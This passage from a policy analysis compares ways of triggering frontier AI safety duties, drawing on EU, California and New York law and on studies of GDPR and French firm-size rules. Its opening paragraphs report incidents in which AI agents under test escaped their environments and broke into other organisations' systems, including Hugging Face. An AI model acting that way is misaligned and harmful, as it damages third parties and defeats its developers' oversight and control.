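The summer's incidents, in which AI agents under test broke into other organisations' computer systems, made those questions more pointed. Officials said in CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them. But it was unclear whether the Act applied. Euronews asked in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, and Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that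 lawyers dispute the Act's reach.

In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but considers the Act applicable once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The official's reading would cover the worst accidents, but only after the model has escaped. It is also hard to reconcile with the guidelines, which start a model's lifecycle at the main training run and require risk assessment throughout. The two could be consistent if a provider's duties extend back to training once it puts the model on the market. A court may have to decide, and until then a developer can't be sure what duties it has for a model it never releases.

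On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which ones had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed (DN, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In October some news outlets had already described an investigation, but in November Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possible later step. No fine had been reported by early December.

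Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked complete information. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. This is a problem for any law that relies on self-reporting, wherever its threshold lies, because companies cannot report what they have not noticed. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil-society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell asked the EU to build its own capacity to check what providers declare about their compute and test results.

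### Releases delayed or withheld in Europe

The claim that matters most to European users is Kaplan's prediction that the code would slow the release of frontier models. Companies have often held back AI products in the EU, and five well-known cases show that their reasons vary.

| Product | What happened | Reason the company or regulator gave | Area of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, about four months after the US | Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information from Google | Privacy |
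| Meta AI assistant | Meta paused the European launch in June 2024 and began it in March 2025 | The Irish regulator asked Meta to delay training on users' public posts | Privacy |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text | Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold them from the EU | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment, mainly the rules on using Europeans' data for training | Privacy |
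| Apple Intelligence | Apple announced a delay in June 2024 and brought the features to European iPhones in spring 2025 | Requirements to make its products work with competitors' | Competition |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Missing from the EU at its launch in December 2024, available by early March 2025 | No specific law | Unclear |

In the four cases with a stated legal reason, that reason was privacy or competition law. All five delays began before August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. Companies may have been preparing for those duties, but none of the stated reasons involved them. Blaming the compute threshold for these delays attributes the effects of other laws to it, and raising or abolishing the threshold would not have brought any of the products to Europe sooner.

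Evidence for Kaplan's prediction would have to come from later releases. The most useful evidence would be a developer launching a model above 10^25 FLOP elsewhere but holding it back from the EU, and giving the safety duties as the reason. The length of the delay would also matter, since a few weeks of extra testing harms users much less than permanent withdrawal.

A company's silence about its reasons is harder to interpret. For example, OpenAI initially launched Sora without the EU, but also without the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where the AI Act does not apply.

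## What studies of other regulations show about innovation

Economists study a regulation's effects by comparing companies it covers with similar companies it doesn't, before and after it takes effect, and attributing the difference to the regulation. Checking whether Sora was also late in countries outside the AI Act is a simple version of this method. Frontier AI laws are too new for a strong study of this kind. By December 2026, California's SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and the European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models for four. The best evidence comes from the EU's privacy law and from French labour rules that apply to firms with 50 or more employees.

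### Early studies of the AI Act

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) counts applications to the European Patent Office before and after three EU policies: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018; the Green Deal, a climate programme announced in 2019; and the AI Act itself. The last two columns of the table count only patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three.

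| Policy and type of patent | Years compared | EU growth | US growth | Growth elsewhere | EU, cross-border only | US, cross-border only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: computer security and cryptography | 2015–17 and 2019–22 | 22.6% | 47.4% | 40.4% | 70.9% | 44.2% |
| Green Deal: climate technology | 2016–18 and 2019–21 | 20.2% | 3.2% | 24.7% | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| AI Act: core AI methods | 2016–20 and 2021 | 97.9% | 78.6% | 102.3% | 126.7% | 104.9% |

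Tomić and Dragičević conclude that none of the policies suppressed innovation because European patenting rose after all three, but it might have risen faster without them. If European security patents would otherwise have grown as quickly as American ones, the GDPR cut that growth by about half. The cross-border figures reverse this result. Tomić and Dragičević consider them a better guide to quality, although they measure international cooperation more directly. Companies also need security and cryptography to comply with the GDPR, so any harm would be more likely to appear in other products, such as apps that depend on advertising.

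The AI result is weaker still. Tomić and Dragičević treated the Commission's April 2021 proposal as the start of the law and had only one year of data after it. That proposal contained no compute threshold and no duties for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later. In a more careful test, they compared the EU with a weighted average of countries that had followed a similar path before 2021. The EU came out 3.8 percentage points ahead, but when they repeated the test on eleven countries without the law, the EU's result ranked seventh of the twelve, so it could easily be chance.

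An International Monetary Fund study, *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, examines share prices around the time of the same proposal. Firms that combined a larger presence in the EU with faster hiring for AI had higher stock returns. Investors apparently did not expect the law to hurt these firms, but they may not have expected it to help innovation either, since a law that kept new competitors out would also raise the share prices of established companies.

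### Investment and apps after the EU's privacy law

The GDPR restricts how companies use personal data and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of annual revenue, whichever is larger. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares venture capital deals in Europe with deals in the United States and the rest of the world. After the law took effect, monthly deals for EU start-ups fell by 26.1 percent relative to those for American start-ups, according to a summary by the journal's publisher (INFORMS, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, 2021). The data run from January 2014 to April 2019, so they cover less than a year under the law.

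The drop was larger for start-ups that relied heavily on data (about 31 percent), which the law should have affected more. It was also larger for companies up to three years old (30.3 percent). Both patterns make it more likely that the GDPR caused the drop.

However, a decline relative to another region can overstate the loss if deals move to that region. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 100 deals a month, and the law moves ten of Europe's to the United States. European deals then fall by 18 percent relative to American ones (90 against 110), although the total is unchanged. Relative to the rest of the world, which gained no deals, they fall by only 10 percent. Jia, Jin and Wagman found similar gaps in both comparisons, so deals moving to the United States probably explain little of their result.

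Some other event in 2018 could also have hurt European start-ups in general. To account for this, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, also compare industries that use a lot of personal data with industries that use less. If data-heavy European start-ups lost 25 percent of their deals relative to American ones, for example, and other European start-ups lost 8 percent, only the difference would count as an effect of the law. The estimated effect is a 19.2 percent relative decline in funding rounds with American investors but no European ones. This supports the earlier finding, but it covers only one source of money, and European investors may have filled part of the gap.

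Neither percentage can be applied to AI investment, because the GDPR covers any start-up that handles Europeans' personal data, while very few AI start-ups will ever train a model near 10^25 FLOP. Two of the explanations that INFORMS reports could still apply. Investors disliked not knowing what regulators would accept, and a start-up that might become a frontier developer by modifying someone else's model faces similar uncertainty. Many start-ups also depended on larger platforms for compliance guidance. An AI start-up depends on a large developer in a different way, because it could lose its main product if the developer withheld a model.

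In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied products instead of investment. They followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps each quarter fell by 47.2 percent. They estimate that in the long run this would cut the value consumers get from apps by 32 percent.

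Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that their study has no proper comparison group. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 37.7 to 50 percent in six countries outside the EU. They think the GDPR affected developers everywhere, since it protects Europeans wherever an app comes from. But the figures would look the same if the GDPR had done nothing and something else had removed apps worldwide.

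A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) suggests that Google's own policy may have caused apps to disappear from its store. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a newer technical standard, and then removed those that had not been updated. The number of apps in Apple's store fell much less. Janßen and colleagues point out that the apps that disappeared had received few updates, which they interpret as a sign that developers did not think complying with the GDPR was worth the cost. But removing outdated apps would produce the same pattern.

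The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. So the GDPR probably discouraged new apps, but the size of the effect is uncertain because there was no comparison group.

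Many of the missing apps would have been popular. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so developers were not just dropping ideas that would have failed. The existing apps that disappeared, by contrast, had on average only 3.3 percent of the market. A study of AI should therefore measure how much people use models as well as how many models there are. Frontier developers may be better than app developers at predicting success, since they spend far more on each product, but they still can't be sure which abilities a new model will have.

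### French firms that stop at 49 employees

In the period economists have studied, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and follow stricter procedures for large layoffs. These duties gave firms a reason to stay just below 50 employees, a behavior economists call bunching.

Suppose each extra employee adds €4,000 a year to a firm's profit, and duties that start at 50 employees cost €30,000 a year. A firm with 49 employees would lose money by hiring up to seven more, since even seven would add only €28,000. Hiring eight would add €32,000, which is more than the duties cost. A firm with enough work for 57 people therefore grows past the threshold, while firms that would otherwise have had 50 to 56 employees stop at 49.

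Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found such a cluster in data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. They compared the number of firms of each size with the smooth curve they would expect without the size threshold. From the difference, they estimate that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They estimate the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely to offset the cost, so more than half of the higher figure comes from wages not falling freely.

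Clustering below a threshold also affects innovation. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), found that the share of firms filing patents drops just below 50 employees. When demand for their products rose, firms just below that size increased innovation much less than other firms did. The paper uses an economic model to estimate that the duties starting at 50 employees reduced innovation in France by about 5 percent. Most of the loss was in small improvements, and the duties had little effect on the most important inventions.

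The same reasoning applies to the developer planning a run of 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, which could get below the American threshold by cutting its compute by about 7 percent. If that compute would add $3 million to its profit, the developer would accept duties that cost $1 million but would shrink the run to avoid duties that cost $7.9 million, the earlier estimate for a ten-person testing team. Light duties should therefore cause little clustering just below the threshold.

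Frontier developers have less opportunity to cluster just below a threshold than French firms do. A firm can stay near 50 employees for years, but the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer whose last model used half the threshold may want to use two and a half times the threshold for its next one, and staying below the threshold would mean giving up most of the improvement. Developers that are trying to catch up are more likely to cluster. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is very close to the EU's threshold, which could be an example of clustering or a coincidence.

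Firms can also easily adjust their employee counts without changing what they do, for example by using contractors. Cutting training compute usually makes a model weaker, though a 7 percent cut would weaken it only slightly. Revenue is more like an employee count. A company heading for $505 million in annual sales could move a $6 million contract from December to January and, if accounting rules allowed it, put off the heavier state duties for a year.

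### Rules that encouraged innovation

The EU's carbon market also has size-based triggers, covering industrial plants only above a certain capacity. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre 2016, cited in Tomić and Dragičević) compares companies that own covered plants with similar companies whose plants fall outside the scheme. The carbon market increased low-carbon patents at the covered companies by as much as 10 percent without reducing their other patents. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of Europe with the United States, because both groups of companies were in the same economy.

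*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes that regulating AI means sacrificing innovation, cites a review of 58 studies in which environmental rules consistently increased innovation. This doesn't establish that the innovation was worth the cost of the rules. Tomić and Dragičević explain that economists still disagree on that question, although there is some support for the claim that regulation prompts innovation. The 2025 paper's evidence on AI is weaker. It includes a survey about digital assets, in which 57 percent of institutional investors called clear regulation the main catalyst for growth.

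A carbon price rewards companies for every tonne they avoid emitting, so they can profit from finding cheaper ways to cut emissions. Frontier AI laws have no equivalent reward. The EU's duty to test models still gives developers a reason to invent cheaper and better tests, and a duty to keep models secure could give them a reason to improve security. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish and follow their own plans, which gives them less reason to innovate. Any innovation these laws encourage is more likely to be in testing and safeguards than in model capabilities.

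### How to measure a chilling effect from frontier AI laws

In Europe, the most practical study would test whether the AI Act delays releases. Researchers would record when each new model became available in the EU and in the United Kingdom, which has a similar privacy law but not the AI Act. They would do this for models released before and after August 2025, including both models above 10^25 FLOP and smaller general-purpose models from the same developers. The smaller models are a useful comparison because the Act's transparency and copyright duties apply to them but its safety duties do not.

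Suppose large models used to reach the EU 10 days after the UK and now arrive 40 days after it, while the delay for smaller models has risen from 5 days to 10. The delay has grown by 30 days for large models and by 5 for smaller ones, so researchers would attribute the 25-day difference to the safety duties. The study would miss any delay that affected every country, for example if a developer finished its European tests before releasing a model anywhere. To detect such a delay, researchers would also need to know when each model finished training, which developers rarely disclose.

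*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) studies state laws on AI-generated campaign material by comparing candidates before and after their own state's law, and with candidates in other states in the same year. This works because each candidate runs in only one state. SB 53 needs a different comparison because it also covers developers outside California.

Researchers could instead compare developers by the size of the runs they were planning before the legislature took up the bill. One group would have planned runs slightly above 10^26 operations, and the other runs of perhaps half that size. Researchers would track whether each run took place, how large it was and whether the developer released the model. They would need dated training plans and contracts for computing power, which only the companies have. To measure investment, they should count deals rather than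 add up their value, because *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that very large deals made up about 73 percent of global AI investment by value.

The small number of models is a harder problem. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 53 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026. If these were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only two or three would be within 10 percent of the upper threshold, so a few extra models there could be clustering or chance. The French researchers, by contrast, had data on thousands of firms. Outsiders' estimates of training compute are also too rough to show whether a model is within 10 percent of a threshold. EU developers report more precise figures to the Commission, but only for models above its threshold, and a test for clustering also needs data on training runs that stopped just below it.

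With so few cases, researchers would learn more by examining individual decisions. They could ask developers which training runs and releases they have cancelled or scaled back since 2025, similar to how Janßen and colleagues questioned German app developers. A company that dislikes the law might blame it for a project that failed for other reasons, so internal documents written at the time of the decision would be better evidence than answers given afterwards.

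## How other triggers change who is wrongly covered and who is missed

Good evidence on chilling effects will take years to collect, but legislators are choosing triggers now. They can still compare triggers by working out which harmless models each would cover and which dangerous ones it would miss.

| Trigger | Harmless models it tends to cover | Dangerous models it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
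| Compute threshold alone | Old or weak models above the line | Efficient, distilled or specialised models below it |
| Compute threshold with a revenue or cost floor | The same, minus those from small companies or cheap runs | The same, plus those from small companies or cheap runs |
| Clause on distilled models | Cheap, limited copies of large models | Copies whose origin nobody can prove |
| Two-stage screen | Those that wrongly fail the test | Those below the first line or that wrongly pass |
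| Rebuttable presumption | Those whose developers cannot prove their case, or don't try | Those below the line or wrongly exempted |
| Threshold that moves with the frontier | Those near the frontier | Those that have fallen behind it |
| Tested capability | Those that wrongly fail the test | Those that nobody tests |
| Size of the company | Harmless work at large companies | Models from smaller companies |
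| Liability only | None in advance | All of them, until harm occurs |

The hypothetical example used earlier to estimate the cost of a misplaced threshold also gives rough numbers for these differences. In it, three models are dangerous. A low compute threshold covers 20 models, including two of the dangerous ones, and a high threshold covers eight, including one. Heavy duties cost $30 million per model and cut the chance of a $1 billion loss by 40 percentage points, so each dangerous model not subject to them adds $400 million in expected losses to the total cost. If heavy duties apply to all 20 models above the low threshold, the total is $1 billion: $600 million for compliance and $400 million for the dangerous model below the threshold.

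### Testing first

A two-stage screen uses a cheap trigger to select models for testing and imposes heavy duties only on those that test as dangerous. Suppose testing costs $1 million for each of the 20 models. If the results are all correct, two models fail and their developers spend $60 million on heavy duties. The dangerous model below the threshold still adds $400 million. The total is $480 million, less than half of what it would be if all 20 models faced heavy duties.

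Real tests flag some safe models and pass some dangerous ones. The next table shows the consequences of both errors, counting a dangerous model that passes the test as missed.

| Design | Models with heavy duties | Dangerous models without them | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0 | 3 | $1.2 billion |
| High line, heavy duties for all | 8 | 2 | $1.04 billion |
| Low line, heavy duties for all | 20 | 1 | $1 billion |
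| Low line, perfect test | 2 | 1 | $480 million |
| Low line, test misses one dangerous model | 1 | 2 | $850 million |
| The same, and three harmless models fail | 4 | 2 | $940 million |
| Low line, test misses both dangerous models | 0 | 3 | $1.22 billion |

A useless test is worse than no law, because developers pay $20 million for nothing. But screening with a test that no harmless models fail costs less than imposing heavy duties on everyone, as long as the test misses fewer than about 70 percent of dangerous models.

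That tolerance shrinks quickly as the possible loss grows. If each dangerous model could cause a $10 billion loss, the test could miss no more than about 6.5 percent of them. A legislature worried mainly about very large catastrophes therefore has a reason to impose some safeguards on every model above the line, whatever its test results. The calculation probably makes that option look better than it is, though, because developers will choose worse safeguards if they don't know what a model can do.

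Besides reducing over-inclusion, a cheap first stage could reduce under-inclusion by making a lower threshold affordable. Catching the third dangerous model would save $370 million after the cost of its heavy duties, enough to test 370 more models.

### Compute as the filter, and capability as the trigger

A testing requirement needs a rule for which models to test. Heim and Koessler recommend compute, because a developer can estimate it before training and most of the companies it selects can afford a test. They add that a cloud provider could confirm the figure without learning how the model works. They would let regulators add other measures later, such as test scores to catch the most capable models and user numbers to catch the most widely used.

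The main weakness of any filter is that models below it are never tested. In the example with a perfect test, the one dangerous model below the threshold accounts for $400 million of the remaining $480 million, so improving the test further would not help.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the think tank Carnegie, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this weakness is getting worse. In September 2024 OpenAI released the reasoning model o1, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

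Heim and Koessler's way of measuring compute would make the problem larger. In 2024 they recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning used so little. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates that post-training used 10 to 20 percent of total compute and that its share was likely to grow. Leaving out post-training would put the planned run of 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP below the American threshold.

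Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer counting every stage should count compute twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether it should count compute used on an experimental technique that did not improve the model. Some future models may keep learning after release, which would make it harder to separate training from use. Two states with the same 10^26 threshold in law could answer these questions differently and disagree about whether the same model is covered.

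A legislature could instead drop the filter and apply the law to any model with a proven dangerous ability. This seems more accurate, but someone would have to test models for the ability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article written shortly after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, argues that testing every new model would require thousands of evaluations and ruin many startups. At $1 million each, tests on 2,000 models would cost $2 billion, more than the $1.2 billion cost of having no law in the example.

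If the law does not require a test, the incentives are worse still, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability acquires new duties while one that never checks does not. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a trigger would discourage developers from investigating their own models, at a time when the public depends on those developers for most of what it knows about the risks. A dangerous ability may also emerge during training, when it is hardest to measure. A two-stage screen largely avoids the incentive not to check, because every developer above the line has to run the test. Developers could still choose an easy test, so the law or a regulator would have to specify how thorough it should be.

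### Letting developers prove a model is harmless

A rebuttable presumption also corrects over-inclusion model by model, but the developer has to ask for the exemption. Suppose all 20 models above the low line face heavy duties, a successful application costs $2 million, and developers win exemptions for 12 of the 18 harmless models. The total falls from $1 billion to $664 million. If the regulator also exempts one of the two dangerous models by mistake, the total rises to $1.04 billion, which is more than it would be with no exemptions.

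A presumption differs from a two-stage screen mainly in that it keeps a model covered when the evidence is unclear, so most mistakes will be over-inclusive. That is sensible if missing a dangerous model is much worse than burdening a harmless one. A presumption works badly when duties are light, because nobody would spend $2 million on a rebuttal to escape a duty that costs $1 million. No attempt at rebuttal in the EU is publicly known, which could mean that developers have made a similar calculation.

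The EU can also designate models below the threshold, which a presumption does not cover, using several criteria in the Act besides compute. According to a committee analysis for the California Legislature, these include a model's size, training cost, test scores and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to a risky model that the numerical thresholds miss.

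### Revenue and cost floors

SB 53 had no revenue floor when it reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025. To avoid overburdening smaller startups, the committee added a floor of $100 million, a figure Anthropic had recently proposed. It was also responding to a report by experts Newsom had appointed after his veto. They had concluded that compute was an imperfect measure of risk and worked best as an easily applied filter for deciding whom to examine more closely.

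A revenue floor removes some companies from the group without anyone looking closely at their models. The legislature later raised the floor to $500 million, and neither figure was based on an estimate of how dangerous smaller companies' models were. The floor still excludes no publicly known developer of a model above 10^26 operations, so legislators could reassure startups without giving up any known coverage.

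Whether a floor is worthwhile depends on the duties. Suppose companies below the floor made four of the 20 models in the example. Exempting them from heavy duties saves $120 million, which is worthwhile if there is less than a 30 percent chance that one of the four is dangerous. The light duties from the earlier example cost $1 million per model and prevent $50 million of expected harm per dangerous model. Exempting the four from those duties saves only $4 million, so the chance would have to be below 8 percent. A floor therefore makes more sense in a law with expensive duties, yet California has one and the EU does not.

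New York first based its financial test on compute spending rather than revenue. According to Cooley, the original RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The law firm Skadden's alert *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that this test was broader than a revenue test because most AI developers do not yet have much revenue. Morrison Foerster also says the switch to revenue narrowed the group with the heavier duties.

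The revenue test could cover more companies than the cost test as computing gets cheaper. If a company with $5 billion in revenue trains a model above 10^26 operations for $80 million, and has trained no other frontier models, the old law would have missed it and the new one gives it the full duties. The old law would have covered the company with $200 million in revenue and a $150 million training run, which escapes the full duties under the new one. A cost test measures how much a developer can spend on AI, which is closer to what makes a model powerful, but a fall in chip prices can exempt a company without making its model any safer.

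In a December 2025 memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Governor Hochul justified changing the Act on the general ground that the bill would impose broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". The amendments addressed this by copying California's definitions, and they dropped the cost test for clarity and uniformity. Neither the governor's statement nor the lawyers' accounts mention any finding that the test had covered the wrong companies.

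### Clauses on distilled models

The same amendment removed New York's clause on distillation. The original Act treated a smaller model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from one and spent at least $5 million doing so, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor did not mention distillation in the quoted objection. California's law never had such a clause, so the deletion was probably a by-product of matching the two laws.

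The clause would have been complicated to apply. In the earlier example, a developer trained a small model on text that its large model had generated. At $2 an hour per chip, generating the text costs about $5.6 million and training the small model costs about $1.3 million. The small model is above the $5 million threshold if both costs count, but well below it if only the training cost does.

The clause would also have missed outsiders who cheaply copied a frontier model's abilities, the people most likely to worry a regulator. A company that did this for $7 million would have made a frontier model in the legal sense, but the Act's main duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total. The clause mattered mostly for large developers' own small models, such as o1-mini. It could have been useful for these, but it would also have covered a cheap model that a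 large company had distilled only to summarise emails.

A broader clause could cover outsiders by dropping the spending requirement for distilled models. Regulators would then have to prove where a model's training data came from, which is difficult if the developer is abroad or denies distilling another model. A two-stage screen avoids this problem because once a model is in the group for testing, how it got its abilities does not matter. But it is hard to get small distilled models into that group without including thousands of other models.

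### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover particular companies rather than particular models. Their sample clause applies to anyone that spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. A covered company would have duties for all its risky activities, including those that involve no particular model.

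Some dangers arise outside any one model, and a test of a single model would miss them. A foreign government could steal a training method and use it to build a powerful model of its own. An employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together could do something that none could do alone. A capable model with no knowledge of biology could work with a weaker one that has it.

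A company-based trigger also avoids the need to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their systems, so a law that requires a report for each new model has to specify how big a change makes a model new. A company-based law could require reports at regular intervals, plus one before any major decision likely to produce a large gain in ability. The trigger should need updating less often too, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do.

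Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a mixed design, in which a company that trains one model above 10^26 operations takes on duties for all its risky activities. The American state laws are similar but narrower. The New York State Senate's amendment, *S. 8828*, applies the required safety framework only to a large developer's frontier models, so a covered company's small reasoning model can still fall outside it.

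Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the most serious objection themselves. If dangerous abilities spread widely, companies well behind the frontier could build models that help someone make a biological weapon, and a spending trigger would not cover those companies. They admit they have no very good answer, and suggest strengthening critical infrastructure against attack. The developer with the $150 million training run would escape their sample clause unless it spent another $850 million on AI development in the same year.

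In the invented example, the total cost depends on which companies make the dangerous models. Suppose five companies exceed the spending trigger and company-wide duties cost each of them $60 million, or $300 million altogether. If they make two of the three dangerous models, the total is $700 million. If they make only one, it is $1.1 billion, which is more than the cost of heavy duties on all 20 models above the low line. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The agents that broke out of their tests belonged to very large companies, but much smaller companies made some of the open-weight models that came close to the frontier in hacking.

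Companies could also try to split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already look through such arrangements in banking and labour law, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading companies. This seems right for the largest developers, but less so for one that spends close to $1 billion and can choose which salaries to count as AI research.

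### Keeping a threshold current

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. One remedy is to set the threshold at a fraction of the largest training run so far, such as a tenth. The largest known run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 and the planned run of 1.08 × 10^26 would be above it. If a rival then trained a model with 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^26 and the law would no longer cover the developer.

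The developer's model would not have changed, so if it could help someone plan an attack before the rival's run, it still could afterwards. A moving line keeps the number of covered models fairly steady, but it is based on the assumption that a model's danger depends on how close it is to the frontier. That is plausible for risks that appear only in the most advanced models, but wrong for an open-weight model with a fixed dangerous skill. The line would also be hard to locate because the leading developers no longer publish their training compute.

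Transformer suggests moving the threshold in response to test results instead. A legislature would set it between one generation of models and the next, test every model above it, and raise it if the tests found nothing dangerous. Test results give a better reason for each change, but the proposal only explains when to raise the threshold. It leaves open whether regulators should eventually lower it as smaller models gain the same abilities.

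The laws also differ in who can change their thresholds. California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions each year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. The version of SB 53 before the Assembly committee in July 2025 would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation. New York's first yearly report, due in January 2028, may also recommend updates, but the threshold is set in the statute.

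California's review also leans towards narrower coverage. The statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.14*, directs the department to keep the definitions focused on frontier models and well-resourced developers. An official who found a dangerous model at a small company would have trouble covering it under those instructions. The July version of the bill addressed this case by requiring the attorney general to report such a danger to the legislature with a plan for managing it, but it barred extending the law to those developers without a new statute.

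Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 FLOP threshold through a type of regulation called a delegated act. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change within three months and can extend that period by another three. In the meantime, the Commission can designate individual models.

Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones on hacking tests within four to seven months, so California's procedure is too slow to respond to a new danger before it spreads. The EU's might be fast enough if the Commission had a proposal ready. But speed makes planning harder. Three months is about as long as the first stage of the example training run, so a developer could begin below the threshold and finish above it. A transition period for runs already under way would solve most of that problem but leave those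 models uncovered for longer.

### Waiting until compliance is cheap

All these designs treat the cost of complying with duties as fixed. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argue that AI itself will reduce it. Future systems could test other models for dangerous abilities, watch for security incidents, write transparency reports and correspond with regulators. Some costs would remain, because software cannot physically guard a data centre or shorten a compulsory six-month wait, and some safety testing needs people.

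O'Keefe and Frazier propose that some duties should begin only when this technology is ready. They illustrate the idea with an imaginary law against exporting models that would make it much easier for a non-expert to engineer a pathogen. The law would cover only models with more than $10 million of training compute. It would take effect a month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test existed which:

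- wrongly flagged no more than 1 percent of harmless models and missed no more than 1 percent of dangerous ones;
- cost no more than $10,000 per model and was available to every covered company on fair terms;
- produced a summary that a person could easily check.

A $10,000 test would cut the cost of testing the 20 models in the example from $20 million to $200,000. For the original $20 million, regulators could test 2,000 models. But even with an error rate of 1 percent, about 20 harmless models would fail, and heavy duties on them would cost $600 million. Models that fail would therefore need a second, more careful test. At $1 million each, the second tests would cost about $23 million, and a much lower first line would then become practical.

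Proving that a test is this accurate would be hard. To be 95 percent confident that it misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous models, a regulator would have to run it on about 300 models known to be dangerous, and it would have to catch every one. Nobody has such a collection, and building one would be hazardous. O'Keefe and Frazier mention the related danger that someone could use the test's results to train a model to engineer pathogens.

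They also acknowledge that dangerous abilities could arrive before the tools do. In the two-stage example, tests and heavy duties cost $80 million and prevent $800 million of expected harm. Even if waiting a year saved the whole $80 million, it would be worthwhile only if less than a tenth of that harm occurred during that year. Waiting is easier to defend for duties that are expensive now and likely to become cheap, such as detailed testing by small companies. Waiting makes little sense for incident reports, which are already cheap and would help regulators decide when the other duties should start.

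### Liability with no advance trigger

The remaining option is to impose no special duties and let injured people sue. Developers of harmless models then don't have to pay for mandatory tests or reports, and they have no threshold to avoid. If a small, distilled or specialised model causes harm, its developer can be sued just as the developer of a large model can. O'Keefe and Frazier add that liability encourages companies to find the most effective precautions, because no regulator has chosen the precautions for them.

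Liability can also be over-inclusive, because a developer that cannot predict how a court will judge its precautions may withhold a harmless model, and no official can clear the model in advance. But the larger error is under-inclusion, because every dangerous model remains free of special duties until it hurts someone. Even then, the victims may have trouble proving which model an attacker used and whether it made a difference.

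The threat of a lawsuit can still prevent harm, but it gives a developer no financial reason to prevent losses beyond what it could pay. Suppose a company has $300 million in assets and its model could cause a $1 billion loss. A safeguard that costs $30 million and cuts the chance of that loss by 5 percentage points is worth $50 million to society. It is worth only $15 million to the company, because the company can't lose more than its $300 million, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. A company with $10 billion in assets would have a reason to buy it, because it could be made to pay the full loss.

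Legislators can combine liability with an advance trigger, as New York's law does by leaving existing rights to sue in place. But its revenue floor, like those in California and Illinois, puts the heavier duties on the companies that already have the most to lose in court and exempts those that a lawsuit is least likely to deter.
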